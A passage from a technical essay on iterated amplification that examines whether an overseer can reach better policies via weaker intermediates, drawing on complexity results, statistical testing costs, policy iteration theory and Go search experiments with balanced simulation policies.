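Reachability belongs to PSPACE because a computer can look for a chain by repeatedly halving it, which is the idea behind Savitch's theorem. Any chain of at most 2ⁿ steps from A to C has a midpoint M. The computer tries every policy as M and checks whether A can reach M, and M can reach C, in at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps each. It checks each half in the same way and reuses the memory from the first half for the second. It therefore stores only about one midpoint for each of n levels, which takes roughly n² bits, although the running time can still be extremely long.

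Reachability is as hard as anything in PSPACE because any program that runs in limited memory can be turned into a reachability problem. A snapshot of the machine at one moment is a string of bits, and a short program can check whether one snapshot leads directly to another. If we treat the snapshots as points in a network, the program outputs "yes" exactly when a "yes" snapshot is reachable from the starting one. A fast method for reachability would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

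Galperin and Wigderson began the study of such networks with *Succinct representations of graphs*, where they could find no non-trivial problem that remained easy. *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016) shows that deciding whether the network contains even one arrow is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, in *A note on succinct representations of graphs* (1986), found that many problems that are already hard on an ordinary network become exponentially harder. *The Complexity of searching implicit graphs* (1995) is closer to the overseer's position because it concerns networks in which a procedure generates the points one step away from a given point. It proves that some natural search problems on these networks are PSPACE-complete or harder.

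The PSPACE result depends on chains that may be exponentially long, and no overseer would run 2ⁿ rounds, but the problem is hard even with only two steps. Suppose A⁺ can train 2ⁿ policies, one for each way of assigning true or false to the n variables of a formula, and each policy can train C if and only if its assignment makes the formula true. Then C is reachable exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Hoagy's worry has the same form, since there are many candidates and nothing to show which ones lead further.

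### What one test costs

So far we have counted a test as one step, but the overseer has to train the candidate on answers from A⁺, amplify it, and score the amplified policy on a set of questions. By Christiano's working figures, each amplified answer takes a day.

Suppose that two candidates have amplified accuracies of 50% and 51%, and that the overseer scores each on its own n questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

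√((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / n).

To tell the two apart at the 95% level, she needs this to be at most 0.01/1.96, which gives n ≈ 19,200 questions for each policy. At a day per answer, that takes 53 years of amplified work per candidate, although many copies could share it. Even then, she has only about an even chance of detecting the difference, because the measured gap will be smaller than the true one half the time. For an 80% chance, she needs about 39,200 questions per policy.

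She needs far fewer questions if she gives both candidates the same ones, because only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If these make up 10% of the total, she needs about 3,800 questions instead of 19,200. Large differences also take far fewer questions to detect, since the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. In the earlier four-policy example, where the votes of A and B differed by 36 points, a few dozen questions would be enough to tell them apart.

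### The best of many noisy scores

Noise is a bigger problem when the overseer picks the highest of many scores. Suppose she tests 1,000 candidates on 200 questions each, and every candidate has a true accuracy of 50%. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 3.2 standard errors too high on average, so the winner will appear to have an accuracy of about 61.5%. With 5,000 candidates, it will appear to have about 63%, because each extra candidate is another chance for a lucky score.

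These sample sizes come from a real procedure. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) add random noise to the weights of a trained language model to create thousands of variants. They score each variant on a small set of questions, keep the best ones, and have those vote on the answers to new questions. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* repeats the procedure with 1,000 to 5,000 variants and 200 questions. Adding variants can't lower the top score on the selection questions, as Gan and Isola note, even if the added variants are bad. Variants of one model probably share many errors, though, so the real overstatement should be smaller than in the calculation above.

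*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a direct check in which researchers made 300 random variants of each of eighteen models, kept the 20 that scored highest, and retested those on questions not used in the selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of only a fifth of the 20 still beat the original model, and for six of the models none did.

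Retesting gives fair scores for the finalists, but it can't recover a good candidate that has already been discarded. Suppose the overseer again tests 1,000 candidates on 200 questions each and keeps the top 20. A candidate that is truly one point better than the others has about a 4% chance of being kept, compared with 2% for each of the others. One that is ten points better has a 78% chance. A first round this short will therefore usually keep a candidate that is much better than the rest, but discard one that is only slightly better.

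### Is the haystack real?

The needle bound holds when useful candidates are extremely rare and testing the others gives no clue to where they are. 𝒜 can be very large without meeting either condition. For example, ordinary training finds good settings of neural networks among an enormous number of possibilities, and policy iteration finds the best of exponentially many policies without trying most of them.

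The number of tests a random search needs depends mainly on the proportion of candidates that are useful. If K of the N candidates are useful, testing them in random order finds one after (N + 1)/(K + 1) tests on average. When one candidate in a thousand is useful, that is about 1,000 tests, whether 𝒜 contains a million policies or 10⁹⁰.

Gan and Isola measured a proportion of this kind, the chance that a random change to a model's weights raises its score by at least a given margin. They found so few improvements around small or untrained models that they too compare the search to finding a needle in a haystack. The proportion rose steadily with size in a family of models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Testing also took little compute. A search through 2,000 variants of a seven-billion-parameter model took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors, or about 19 processor-seconds per variant.

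This is encouraging for random search, but it is little evidence about weaker intermediates. A weaker intermediate looks worse than the original model on its own and may lie far from it, whereas the improved variants are better on their own and lie close to it. Some of the gains were also superficial. In one GSM8K experiment, the voting variants gained correct answers on 12.3% of the questions through better reasoning and on 19.0% only by putting an answer in the expected format. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* reports similar gains on most reasoning tasks from adding a fixed random bias to the model's output scores, without changing any weights. Gan and Isola saw the gains level off, and suggest that further gains may require searching farther from the original model, where good variants could again be very rare.

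Even when useful candidates are rare, test results can help the searcher find them. Droste and colleagues consider scores that add up a separate contribution from each bit of a description. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 candidates, but the searcher needs only 21 tests, one with every bit off and one with each bit switched on alone. These tests show how much each bit contributes, and the searcher then combines the helpful ones. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, but if each test gives the number of pairs in the wrong order, the searcher can find the right order within 11 tests.

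The same task can be easy or hard depending on what a test returns. One example is finding the shortest routes from one place to every other. If a test returns only the total length of a proposed set of routes, almost every set can look equally bad, because a single impossible connection makes the total infinite. If it returns the length of each route separately, the number of tests needed grows only linearly. An overseer might likewise learn much more from a candidate's amplified results on each kind of question than from their average.

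But clues can also be misleading. In a problem called a *trap*, the score rises with the number of 1s in the description, except that one hidden description has the highest score. A search that follows the score usually ends at all 1s and does much worse than random guessing. An overseer who uses direct performance to look for a weaker intermediate could have the same problem. Droste and colleagues also show that the worst-case search time can be exponential even when every candidate except the best has a better neighbour, because the path of improvements can be exponentially long.

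Research on short descriptions of networks and on automated planning has had similarly mixed results. Restricting the program that describes a network to a simple type of logical formula makes some problems much easier but leaves others as hard as before. Wagner's *The complexity of combinatorial problems with succinct input representation* (1986) compares several kinds of description, and a question that is easy under one can be hard under another. In planning, a computer looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw (2013) prove that deciding whether a plan exists remains PSPACE-complete even if the variables never depend on each other in a circle.

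Nobody has shown that a real amplification procedure produces a network as hard as these worst cases. Hoagy's objection is therefore best read as a claim that we lack a low-compute measurement that predicts how well a candidate will amplify. The number of policies doesn't rule out such a measurement.

### Reachable by a stated procedure, within a stated budget

Christiano's definition requires only that a chain exists. Planning researchers distinguish deciding whether a chain exists from producing one, and the title of one of their papers gives the result: *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation*. Hoagy didn't spell out a stronger definition, but one might be that C is reachable from A by procedure P within resource limit b if P, starting from A, produces C with probability at least 95% using total resources of at most b.

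The procedure may use test scores and stored policies, but not information that only the finished chain would provide. This rules out deliberately picking W in Christiano's random-function example. The budget has to include the candidates she rejects. If she tests 1,000 candidates in each of ten rounds, she runs 10,000 tests to get a chain of ten new policies.

The definition needs a probability because the tests are noisy. A procedure that independently has a 95% chance of making the right choice in each round gets through ten rounds without a mistake only 60% of the time. To reach 95% overall, it has to be right about 99.5% of the time in each round.

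At a fixed budget b, this kind of reachability is no longer transitive. If B is reachable from A within b, and C is reachable from B within b, then getting from A to C may take 2b, and the chance of success may fall to about 90%. Even this holds only if the procedure produces B itself. If it produces a different policy that is at least as good as B, that policy might amplify worse, and the step to C could fail.

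A successful training run is direct evidence of reachability in this stronger sense. The 2018 experiments provided this evidence for their five tasks, although estimating the probability of success would take repeated runs. A failed run shows much less, since a different procedure might have succeeded on the same budget.

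## When do local improvements reach the best policy anyway?

In some problems, a series of small improvements leads to the best of exponentially many policies without ever making the policy worse. The standard example is *policy iteration*, which Ronald Howard described in 1960. It solves a *Markov decision process*, a problem with finitely many states and finitely many actions in each. An action earns a reward and leads to a next state, possibly at random. A policy picks an action for every state, so with n states and k actions in each there are kⁿ policies. The *value* of a policy at a state is the expected total reward from following it from that state, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1.

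### Evaluate, switch, repeat

In each round, we first compute the current policy's value at every state. Then, for each state, we compute the value of taking each action once and following the current policy afterwards. If any action beats the current one, we switch to the best action. We stop when a round changes no actions.

A round never lowers the value of any state. Let π be the old policy and π′ the new one. We chose π′ so that using it for one step and π afterwards is at least as good as π in every state. Using π′ for two steps before returning to π is at least as good as using it for one, because the same comparison holds in whatever state the first step reaches. The same argument applies to each further step. Discounting makes what happens after those steps matter less and less, so using π′ forever is at least as good as π in every state. It is strictly better wherever an action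 switched. The method therefore never returns to an earlier policy and must eventually stop.

The policy at which local improvement stops is optimal. Suppose no action looks better than π's own. Then for any other policy σ, using σ for one step and π afterwards is no better than using π throughout. By the same reasoning, using σ for two steps, or any number of steps, before switching to π is no better, so using σ forever is no better either.

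We can treat one round of policy iteration as the amplification of a policy. If 𝒜 contains all kⁿ policies, the greedy rule leads from any of them to the optimal one, which is at least as good as everything else in 𝒜. Every policy is then reachable from every other, and there are no obstructions.

### A weaker start that improves more

This holds even though a weaker policy can gain more from a round than a stronger one. Suppose we start at s and move to x or y, where we collect a single undiscounted reward and stop. At x we can choose a reward of 1 or 5, and at y, 0.9 or 1.1. The stronger policy moves to y and takes 1.1, but would take 1 at x. The weaker policy moves to x and takes 1, but would take 0.9 at y.

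| | Stronger start: value at s, x, y | Weaker start: value at s, x, y |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.1, 1, 1.1 | 1, 1, 0.9 |
| After one round | 1.1, 5, 1.1 | 5, 5, 1.1 |
| After two rounds | 5, 5, 1.1 | 5, 5, 1.1 |

In the first round, both policies learn to take 5 at x, but the choice at s still depends on the old values. For the stronger policy, these are 1 at x and 1.1 at y, so it keeps going to y. The weaker policy was already going to x, so it gets the 5 immediately.

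Amplification is not order-preserving here, so the earlier proof that the greedy rule is enough doesn't apply. The greedy rule still succeeds because a round of policy iteration always improves a policy that isn't yet optimal. Starting from the stronger policy, an overseer could train the weaker one and amplify that, but she would reach 5 at s on the second amplification, the same as with the greedy rule.

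### How many rounds it takes

With a fixed discount factor γ, the number of rounds is manageable. The new policy is at least as good as taking one optimal action and then following the old policy. Compared with the optimal policy, that combination loses only γ times what the old policy loses from the next state onwards, so the largest gap between the current policy and the optimal one shrinks by at least a factor of γ per round. With γ = 0.9, the gap falls below 1% of its initial size within 44 rounds, however many states there are.

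Reaching the exact optimum takes longer, but a similar argument limits the number of rounds. Suppose the policy is not yet optimal. In each state, measure the loss from taking its action once and acting optimally afterwards, and let δ be the largest such loss. The policy loses at most δ at each step, so its gap from the optimum is at most δ/(1 − γ), and after k more rounds the gap is at most γᵏδ/(1 − γ). Any policy that still used the action with loss δ would have a gap of at least δ in that state, so once γᵏ is less than 1 − γ, the policy can never use that action there again. With γ = 0.9, this takes 22 rounds. If there are 100 states with two actions each, at most 100 actions must be eliminated, so policy iteration needs at most 2,200 rounds to find the best of about 10³⁰ policies.

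Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration runs in time polynomial in the number of states and actions when the discount factor is fixed, as Zhong and Ye recall in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026). *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) tightened the bounds.

These limits become useless as γ approaches 1 and rewards far in the future count almost fully. *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (Fearnley, 2010) constructs an undiscounted problem in which the method needs at least 2ⁿ rounds. The problem's policies represent the settings of an n-bit binary counter, and the method has to pass through every setting. Setting any unset bit would improve the policy, but a chain of other states provides slightly more attractive alternatives, which last longer for higher bits. The method therefore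 sets the lowest unset bit first. This makes it reset all the lower bits, and the count continues. The construction uses about seven states per bit, so about 350 states force more than 10¹⁵ rounds.

Fearnley's problem includes a few random moves. For problems with no randomness, *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) showed only that the number of rounds can grow with the square of the number of states. Zhong and Ye have now proved that it can grow exponentially for these problems too, even with two actions per state, but their proof uses an extreme discount factor, which differs from 1 by less than 4⁻ᴺ for N states.

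Zhong and Ye also compare this with Dantzig's rule, which switches only the single action with the largest improvement and then evaluates the policy again. On problems without randomness, that rule needs only polynomially many rounds. Changing every state at once can be exponentially slower because it chooses each state's action using values that the other switches then make out of date. Still, both rules improve the policy at every step. Fearnley notes that policy iteration works well in practice despite the worst case.

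### When two states must share one action

The proofs assume that we can change the action in one state without changing the actions in the others. A policy class of limited size may not allow this. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right costs nothing, and crossing in either direction costs 2. If γ is above ½, it is best to go right and stay there.

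Suppose the policy can't tell the two states apart, so it chooses "right" with the same probability θ in both. The class still contains the best policy, at θ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the total expected cost from the left state works out as

10 + 19θ − 27θ².

Always choosing left has a cost of 10, and always choosing right has a cost of 2. But choosing right with probability θ = 0.1 has a cost of 11.6, because crossing adds to the cost and the policy usually then crosses back, which adds to it again. The cost keeps rising until θ is about 0.35, so a local search that starts below that point moves towards θ = 0 and gets stuck. A global search could find the best policy by testing the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

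Unrestricted policy iteration would also succeed. If it starts from "always left", its first round gives a policy that stays put in both states, and its second gives "always right". The restricted class doesn't include the policy that stays put, because it takes a different action in each state.

A weaker intermediate policy doesn't help either, if amplification is one round of unrestricted policy iteration. Amplifying "always left" gives the policy that stays put, which loses 10 starting from the left and nothing starting from the right. Within the class, this policy is at least as good as those with θ up to 19/27 (about 0.70) and no others. Amplifying any of these gives the stay-put policy again, if we break the tie at 19/27 in favour of staying. None of them can therefore train a policy with θ above 19/27, so the class splits into two parts with an obstruction between them.

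Looking further ahead removes the obstruction. Suppose amplification plans the next four steps before falling back on "always left". Crossing now and staying on the right costs 2, plus 0.9⁴ × 11 ≈ 7.2 for what the old policy does afterwards. The total of 9.2 is below 10, the cost of staying on the left, so the amplified policy crosses and becomes "always right", which the class can represent.

### Closure under policy improvement

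Bhandari and Russo identify the property that the merged-state class lacks, which is being *closed under policy improvement*. A class has this property if, starting from any policy in the class, a round of policy iteration can produce another policy in the class. This condition is weaker than requiring the class to contain every policy, but stronger than requiring it to contain the best one.

A restricted class of policies can be closed under improvement when it suits the problem. Suppose someone is selling a house and accepts the first offer above a fixed threshold. To improve this policy, she works out how much she can expect to get if she rejects the current offer and keeps using the old threshold. The improved policy accepts any offer worth more than that, so it is also a threshold policy. Similarly, in some engineering control problems, improving a policy that is a linear function of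 the state gives another linear function.

Bhandari and Russo prove that every point where local search can stop is globally optimal if the class is closed and some other conditions hold. Performance has to vary smoothly with the policy's parameters, the starting states have to cover every part of the problem that matters, and the optimisation within a single round can't have suboptimal stopping points. The two-state example meets all of these conditions except closure.

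Problems with a fixed number of stages don't need the closure condition if each stage has its own parameters and the search can start from any stage. The policy class then only has to contain an optimal policy, although the conditions on the starting states and the individual stages still apply. Roughly, the last stage can reach its best policy because it doesn't depend on any later stage, then the stage before it can, and so on back to the first.

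They also consider a class that is only approximately closed, where the best available update falls short of a full round by at most ε on average. Any resting point is then within

κε/(1 − γ)

of the optimum, measured as average cost per step. The number κ reflects how well the starting states cover those that matter. With 100 equally likely starting states, all that the general bound guarantees is that κ is at most 100. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the formula permits an error of 1, which is no guarantee at all when costs lie between 0 and 1. Much better coverage or a much smaller ε would be needed to make it informative.

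### Moving only part of the way

Estimated values cause trouble even when the class is large. If the estimates are off by up to ε, a full switch to the actions that look best can lower the policy's value by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), or 18ε when γ = 0.9. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed moving only part of the way. Their *conservative policy iteration* uses the update

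π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′,

which means following the proposed policy π′ with probability α and the old policy π otherwise.

Mixing in a proposal can improve π even if the proposal is worse in some states. Let 𝔸 be the proposal's average advantage, which is how much better its actions are than π's across the states that π visits. If 𝔸 is positive and rewards lie between 0 and R, then following the proposal a fraction α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4R of the time, and π otherwise, guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the new policy follows the proposal 0.25% of the time and gains at least 0.00125. On Kakade and Langford's scale the score can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 800 such steps.

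The method may be slow, but its limit on the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of states. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) gives this limit as 72γV²/ε², where V is the largest possible value and ε is the error in choosing the proposals. With γ = 0.9, V = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 648,000 rounds. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) applies the method to two-player games with hidden information, and averages each improved rule into the current policy.

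In *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration*, Scherrer and Geist (2014) extended the guarantee from this algorithm to local search in general. They call a class of policies *convex* if it contains every random mixture of its members, and they prove that any local optimum in such a class is within a certain distance of the global one.

But convexity can't replace closure, because the merged-state class is convex and "always left" is a bad local optimum in it. The theorem still holds there, because its bound on the gap in cost between a local optimum and the best policy includes a term for how badly the class can fail to represent its own improvements. If the two starting states are equally likely, the bound for "always left" is about 128. The actual gap is 9.5, and no policy can cost more than 20. If the class can represent its own improvements perfectly, the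 term vanishes and any exact local optimum is global.

Moving gradually did help in Scherrer and Geist's experiments. They generated 540 random problems with 50 to 200 states and ran each method 30 times on every problem, using noisy and simplified value estimates. Mixing in each update with a weight of 0.1 gave clearly lower and less variable errors than switching completely to the new policy.

### What a distilled network has and lacks

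The condition on starting states is the easiest one for iterated amplification to meet. The overseer chooses the training questions, so she can include rare ones and the subquestions that harder questions lead to.

But a network doesn't have a separate setting for each question. Training it to correct one answer changes the weights behind many others, so questions are partly merged, much like the two states above. A larger network can separate more of them. Bhandari and Russo expect deep networks to be approximately closed, but they don't measure the error for a real network, and that error would have to be small for every policy that training passes through. In the 2018 experiments, each learner stayed somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, which suggests that the error was not zero.

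The set of policies a network can represent isn't convex either. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally give a network that behaves like a random mixture of them, and Scherrer and Geist regard finding a useful convex parameterisation as an open problem. An overseer could get a true mixture by choosing one of the networks at random for each question, but she would have to store every network in the mixture. Distilling the mixture into one network would save storage but bring back the imitation error.

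According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), policy iteration can oscillate or diverge when the values are approximate, even with unlimited data. The paper also points out that no version of conservative policy iteration for function approximators, such as neural networks, had kept the guarantee of improvement at every step.

The result for problems with stages may be more useful. If hard questions always break down into easier ones, the overseer could train a separate network for each level of difficulty, starting with the easiest. Retraining the network for hard questions would then leave the answers to easy ones unchanged. Each network would still need to be able to represent good answers at its level, and training would need to find them.

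A larger difference is that policy iteration has a reward that defines the best policy. When it can't find an improvement, the policy is optimal by that measure. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks without such a reward, so when it stops, we know only that this overseer and this procedure can't improve the policy. Policy P, in the earlier example with ten problems, got stuck this way well short of the best policy.

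### Potential functions

A change that brings a policy closer to a better one may not improve its present performance. In the three-state example, the stronger policy is worth 1.1 at s, and no single change raises that. Learning to take the 5 at x makes no difference while the policy still goes to y, and going to x before learning to take the 5 lowers the value to 1. A search that changed one action at a time and looked only at the value at s would stop at the policy worth 1.1.

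The sum of the values at s, x and y gives a better signal. It starts at 3.2, rises to 7.2 when the policy learns to take 5 at x, and rises to 11.1 when the policy then goes to x. This sum is a *potential function*, a score that at least one available step can raise whenever the policy is short of the goal. If each step raises the score by at least a fixed amount and the score has an upper limit, the search reaches the goal within a predictable number of steps. The search never has to lower the score, even if present performance stays flat or falls along the way.

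Kakade and Langford use a similar score, which measures how well a policy does from a broad spread of starting states, including ones it would rarely reach. In one of their examples, a policy that moves at random along a chain of 50 states takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal from the far end. A search that always starts at that end would find no reward in any reasonable time, but one that can also start near the goal gets useful feedback immediately. They warn, however, that within a restricted class of policies, the one with the best broad score may do badly from the starting states that matter.

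The four-policy voting example also has a potential function, which is accuracy after a vote of eleven. This rises from A to S to B to the target C, so every policy except C can train one with a higher score. Direct accuracy is not a potential function, because A can train only S, which is less accurate. An overseer who chose by accuracy after the vote would pick B over A without knowing anything about their patterns of errors.

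If a target is reachable from every policy, a potential function exists, since we can score each policy by the fewest rounds it needs to reach the target. But computing that score requires knowing the chain, and the overseer needs a score she can measure without it. Amplified accuracy is such a score, but it isn't guaranteed to work outside this example. It measures only the result of the next round, so it could lead her to a policy that amplifies well once and then can't train anything better.

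## What happened when Go programs put a stronger policy inside their search?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Every game ends with a winner, so programmers could measure how well a policy played alone and how well a program played when it used that policy in a search. From 2006, the leading programs ran a fast, simple policy thousands of times before making each move. In several experiments, making the fast policy a better player made the program play worse.

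### How the search amplifies a policy

The simplest version tries every legal move. After each one, the program plays many games to the end, using the fast policy for both sides, and then chooses the move that won most often. Even careless games can be informative. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, suggest that a varied set of games represents the uncertainty about what will happen next. A policy that always made the same move in a given position would play out the same game every time, and the program would be badly misled if the real game went differently.

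*Monte Carlo tree search* also stores what it learns from each simulated game. It builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one, and records how often each move was tried and how often it led to a win. While a simulated game is still inside the tree, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the move's share of wins so far, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose N = 100 and c = 0.5. A move with 55% wins in 60 tries scores 0.69, while one with 50% wins in four tries scores 1.04, so the program tries the second move next. Once the game leaves the tree, the fast policy plays it to the end. The program then updates its records and typically adds one new position to the tree.

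If the fast policy is A, the whole search is A⁺. Gelly and Silver note that this search converges on perfect play as the number of simulated games grows without limit, because the tree gradually replaces the fast policy. A plurality vote has no such guarantee. But a real program has to move after a few thousand simulated games, when most of the moves in those games still come from the fast policy.

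### A strong player that barely beat random moves

In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, Gelly and Silver (2007) tested two fast policies on a 9×9 board. One came from MoGo, the strongest 9×9 program at the time, and consisted of a few handwritten rules, such as rescuing a stone about to be captured. The other had learned the value of small patterns of stones by playing against itself. With little or no randomness added, the learned policy beat MoGo's rules in over 90% of games.

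They then put each policy inside the search, with 5,000 simulated games per move, and played against GnuGo, a conventional program. The search won 48.6% of its games with MoGo's rules, 9.4% with the learned policy, and 8.9% with completely random moves.

A lack of variety, which would make simulated games less useful, doesn't seem to explain this. Gelly and Silver had tried three ways of adding randomness to the learned policy and used the most accurate setting. They had also simulated 1,000 games from each of 200 positions whose values they had labelled by hand. However much randomness they added, the learned policy's average results were far less accurate than those of MoGo's rules. They concluded that each policy leads to its own mix of games, and that a mix skewed towards unlikely outcomes gives misleading averages even if the individual moves are good.

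The learned knowledge did help when Gelly and Silver used it to give new positions in the tree a starting value and kept MoGo's rules for the simulated games. With this change, an improved version of the search went from 60% wins to 69% against a higher level of GnuGo. A starting value matters less as results come in, whereas a biased policy affects every simulated game.

### Strength and balance

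Two years later, Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, gave a precise account of what the search needs from its policy. Let V*(s) be the result from position s if both sides play perfectly. A move from s to s′ makes an error of

δ = V*(s′) − V*(s).

A policy is *strong* if its errors are small, which they measure by the average of δ². It is *balanced* if its errors cancel out on average. Their measure of imbalance over a whole game is

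B = E[(E[z | s] − V*(s))²],

where z is the result of a simulated game. The inner average is over simulated games from one position, and the outer average is over positions. A perfect policy is both strong and balanced, but an imperfect one can have either property without the other.

They illustrate this with an artificial game of 100 alternating moves, starting from a position worth 0. Each move gives away a random amount, drawn from an exponential distribution. Suppose one player gives away 0.1 per move on average and the other 0.2. Over 50 moves each, they give away an average of 5 and 10, so the average result is wrong by 5. If both players instead give away 0.5 per move on average, each gives away an average of 25, and the average result is correct.

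The games between the weaker players vary more, with a standard deviation of 5.0, compared with 1.6 for the stronger players. But averaging 30 games reduces the weaker players' typical error to 5/√30, or about 0.9. The stronger players' error stays at about 5.0 because it is mostly bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. So the players who are better at every move give the worse evaluation. The advantage of balance depends on running many simulations. With a single game, the typical errors are nearly the same, at 5.0 for the weaker pair and 5.2 for the stronger pair. With 3,000 games, they are 0.09 and 5.0.

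The program only has to rank moves, so a bias of 5 in every position would do no harm, but a bias that differs between positions makes the ranking worse. For example, a policy that defends better than it attacks will overrate whichever side is defending.

### The 5×5 experiment

Silver and Tesauro tested the idea on small boards with policies that all used the same 107 small patterns of stones, each with an adjustable weight. They trained one policy to imitate an expert program's moves, and another by *reinforcement learning*, which raises the probability of moves that lead to wins. They trained a third for balance, by comparing the average result of simulated games from a position with an evaluation from a deep search by Fuego, a much stronger program. If Black won the simulated games too rarely, they adjusted the weights so that Black would win more often.

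They then entered each policy in a tournament twice, once playing alone and once inside a simple search with 100 simulated games per legal move and no tree. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. These are the ratings on the 5×5 board:

| Policy | Alone | Inside the search |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 1031 |
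| Imitation | 671 | 1107 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20,000 games | 816 | 1234 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 |
| Trained for balance | 719 | 1367 |

The two reinforcement-learning entries are the same policy at different stages of training. Another 80,000 training games made it 131 rating points stronger alone but 75 points weaker inside the search. The ratings imply that the later version would beat the earlier one in about 68% of games when both play alone, but in only about 39% when both play inside the search. Amplification was therefore not order-preserving here, at least when we compare policies by their average results. Silver and Tesauro chose the 20,000-game version because its evaluations were the most accurate. They suggest that further training made the policy too deterministic.

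The policy trained for balance was 228 points weaker than the fully trained reinforcement learner when each played alone, but 208 points stronger when each was used inside the search. It was also weaker alone and stronger inside the search on the 6×6 board.

Hoagy worried about finding a useful weaker policy among exponentially many. Silver and Tesauro found one with ordinary local search because they changed the score that training optimized. But they relied on Fuego for accurate evaluations, and an overseer trying to get past the limits of her current system has no stronger system to provide them.

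The results also suggest that a good policy for one search may be a bad one for another. Fuego's own fast policy used patterns that programmers had designed for searches on larger boards. On the 5×5 board, it rated 689 inside the search, well below the rating for random moves.

### Larger boards and a conflicting result

In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice* (2010), Huang, Coulom and Lin removed the need for a stronger program by having their own program, Erica, evaluate 5,000 positions from its own games on a 9×9 board, using 100,000 simulated games for each. They then trained Erica's fast policy to match these evaluations. Erica won 69% of its games against Fuego with its previous policy, which imitated strong players, and 78% with the new one. This was the best result from the training run. Other versions from that run, trained for 40 to 200 rounds, won between 73% and 77%,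 so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

The balanced policy gave high weights to some very ugly shapes. Huang and colleagues speculate that these moves help simulated games correctly settle which groups of stones survive. But they didn't measure how well either policy played alone, so the experiment supports training for balance but doesn't show that a weaker policy amplified better. On the 19×19 board, the program won 33% of its games against GnuGo with the balanced weights learned on the small board, compared with 42% with the imitation policy. Increasing one weight by hand raised its win rate with the balanced policy to 41%.

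Fernando and Müller, in *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, found less support for balance. They removed rules one at a time from Fuego's fast policy and measured how often simulated games contained an even number of blunders, where a blunder is a move that changes who should win. After an even number of blunders, the player who should have won at the start still wins. This measure didn't predict how well the search played. Without the rule for rescuing threatened stones, 85 of 100 simulated games had an even number of blunders, compared with 72 for the full policy, yet the search won only 18% of its games against the full version.

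Policies that lost fewer points per move, however, did tend to produce a stronger search. Fernando and Müller note that their count of blunders was a crude test of balance. In some positions, both sides kept missing the same decisive move, so it was largely chance whether their blunder counts came out even. Still, the results are a reason to think playing strength matters. A policy's errors have to be small or cancel out, and among practical policies, those with smaller errors may often be the better choice.

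### AlphaGo's two networks

By 2016, deep neural networks had replaced simple patterns as the main guide to the search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's program AlphaGo. The team trained a network to imitate human experts on 30 million positions, then trained a copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for winning games. The copy won over 80% of its games against the original, but AlphaGo played better when the original guided its search.

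The network's job in the search was to suggest which moves to examine. Each move received a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + n),

where P is the probability that the network gave the move and n is the number of times the search had tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.5, and an unexpected but good move only 0.001. If both moves have the same estimated value, the search will try the favourite 500 times before it looks at the other. If the good move's probability is 0.1, the search will reach it after five tries.

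This fits Silver and colleagues' explanation that humans choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. But they qualified that explanation with "presumably", and it remains a guess. Other differences between the networks could have produced the same result.

AlphaGo also had a *value network*, which estimated the winner of a position without playing it out. This network worked better when it was trained on games played by the stronger, reinforcement-learned policy than on games played by the imitation policy. In both AlphaGo and the 2007 experiment, knowledge from stronger play improved the search when it was used to estimate the values of positions. There may therefore be no single policy that amplifies best, since one procedure can use a policy in several ways.

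AlphaGo also used a weak policy to finish simulated games, only because it was fast. This policy matched expert moves just 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the imitation network, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds, making it 1,500 times faster. The version of AlphaGo that averaged the results of these simulated games with the value network's estimates won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

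### AlphaGo Zero

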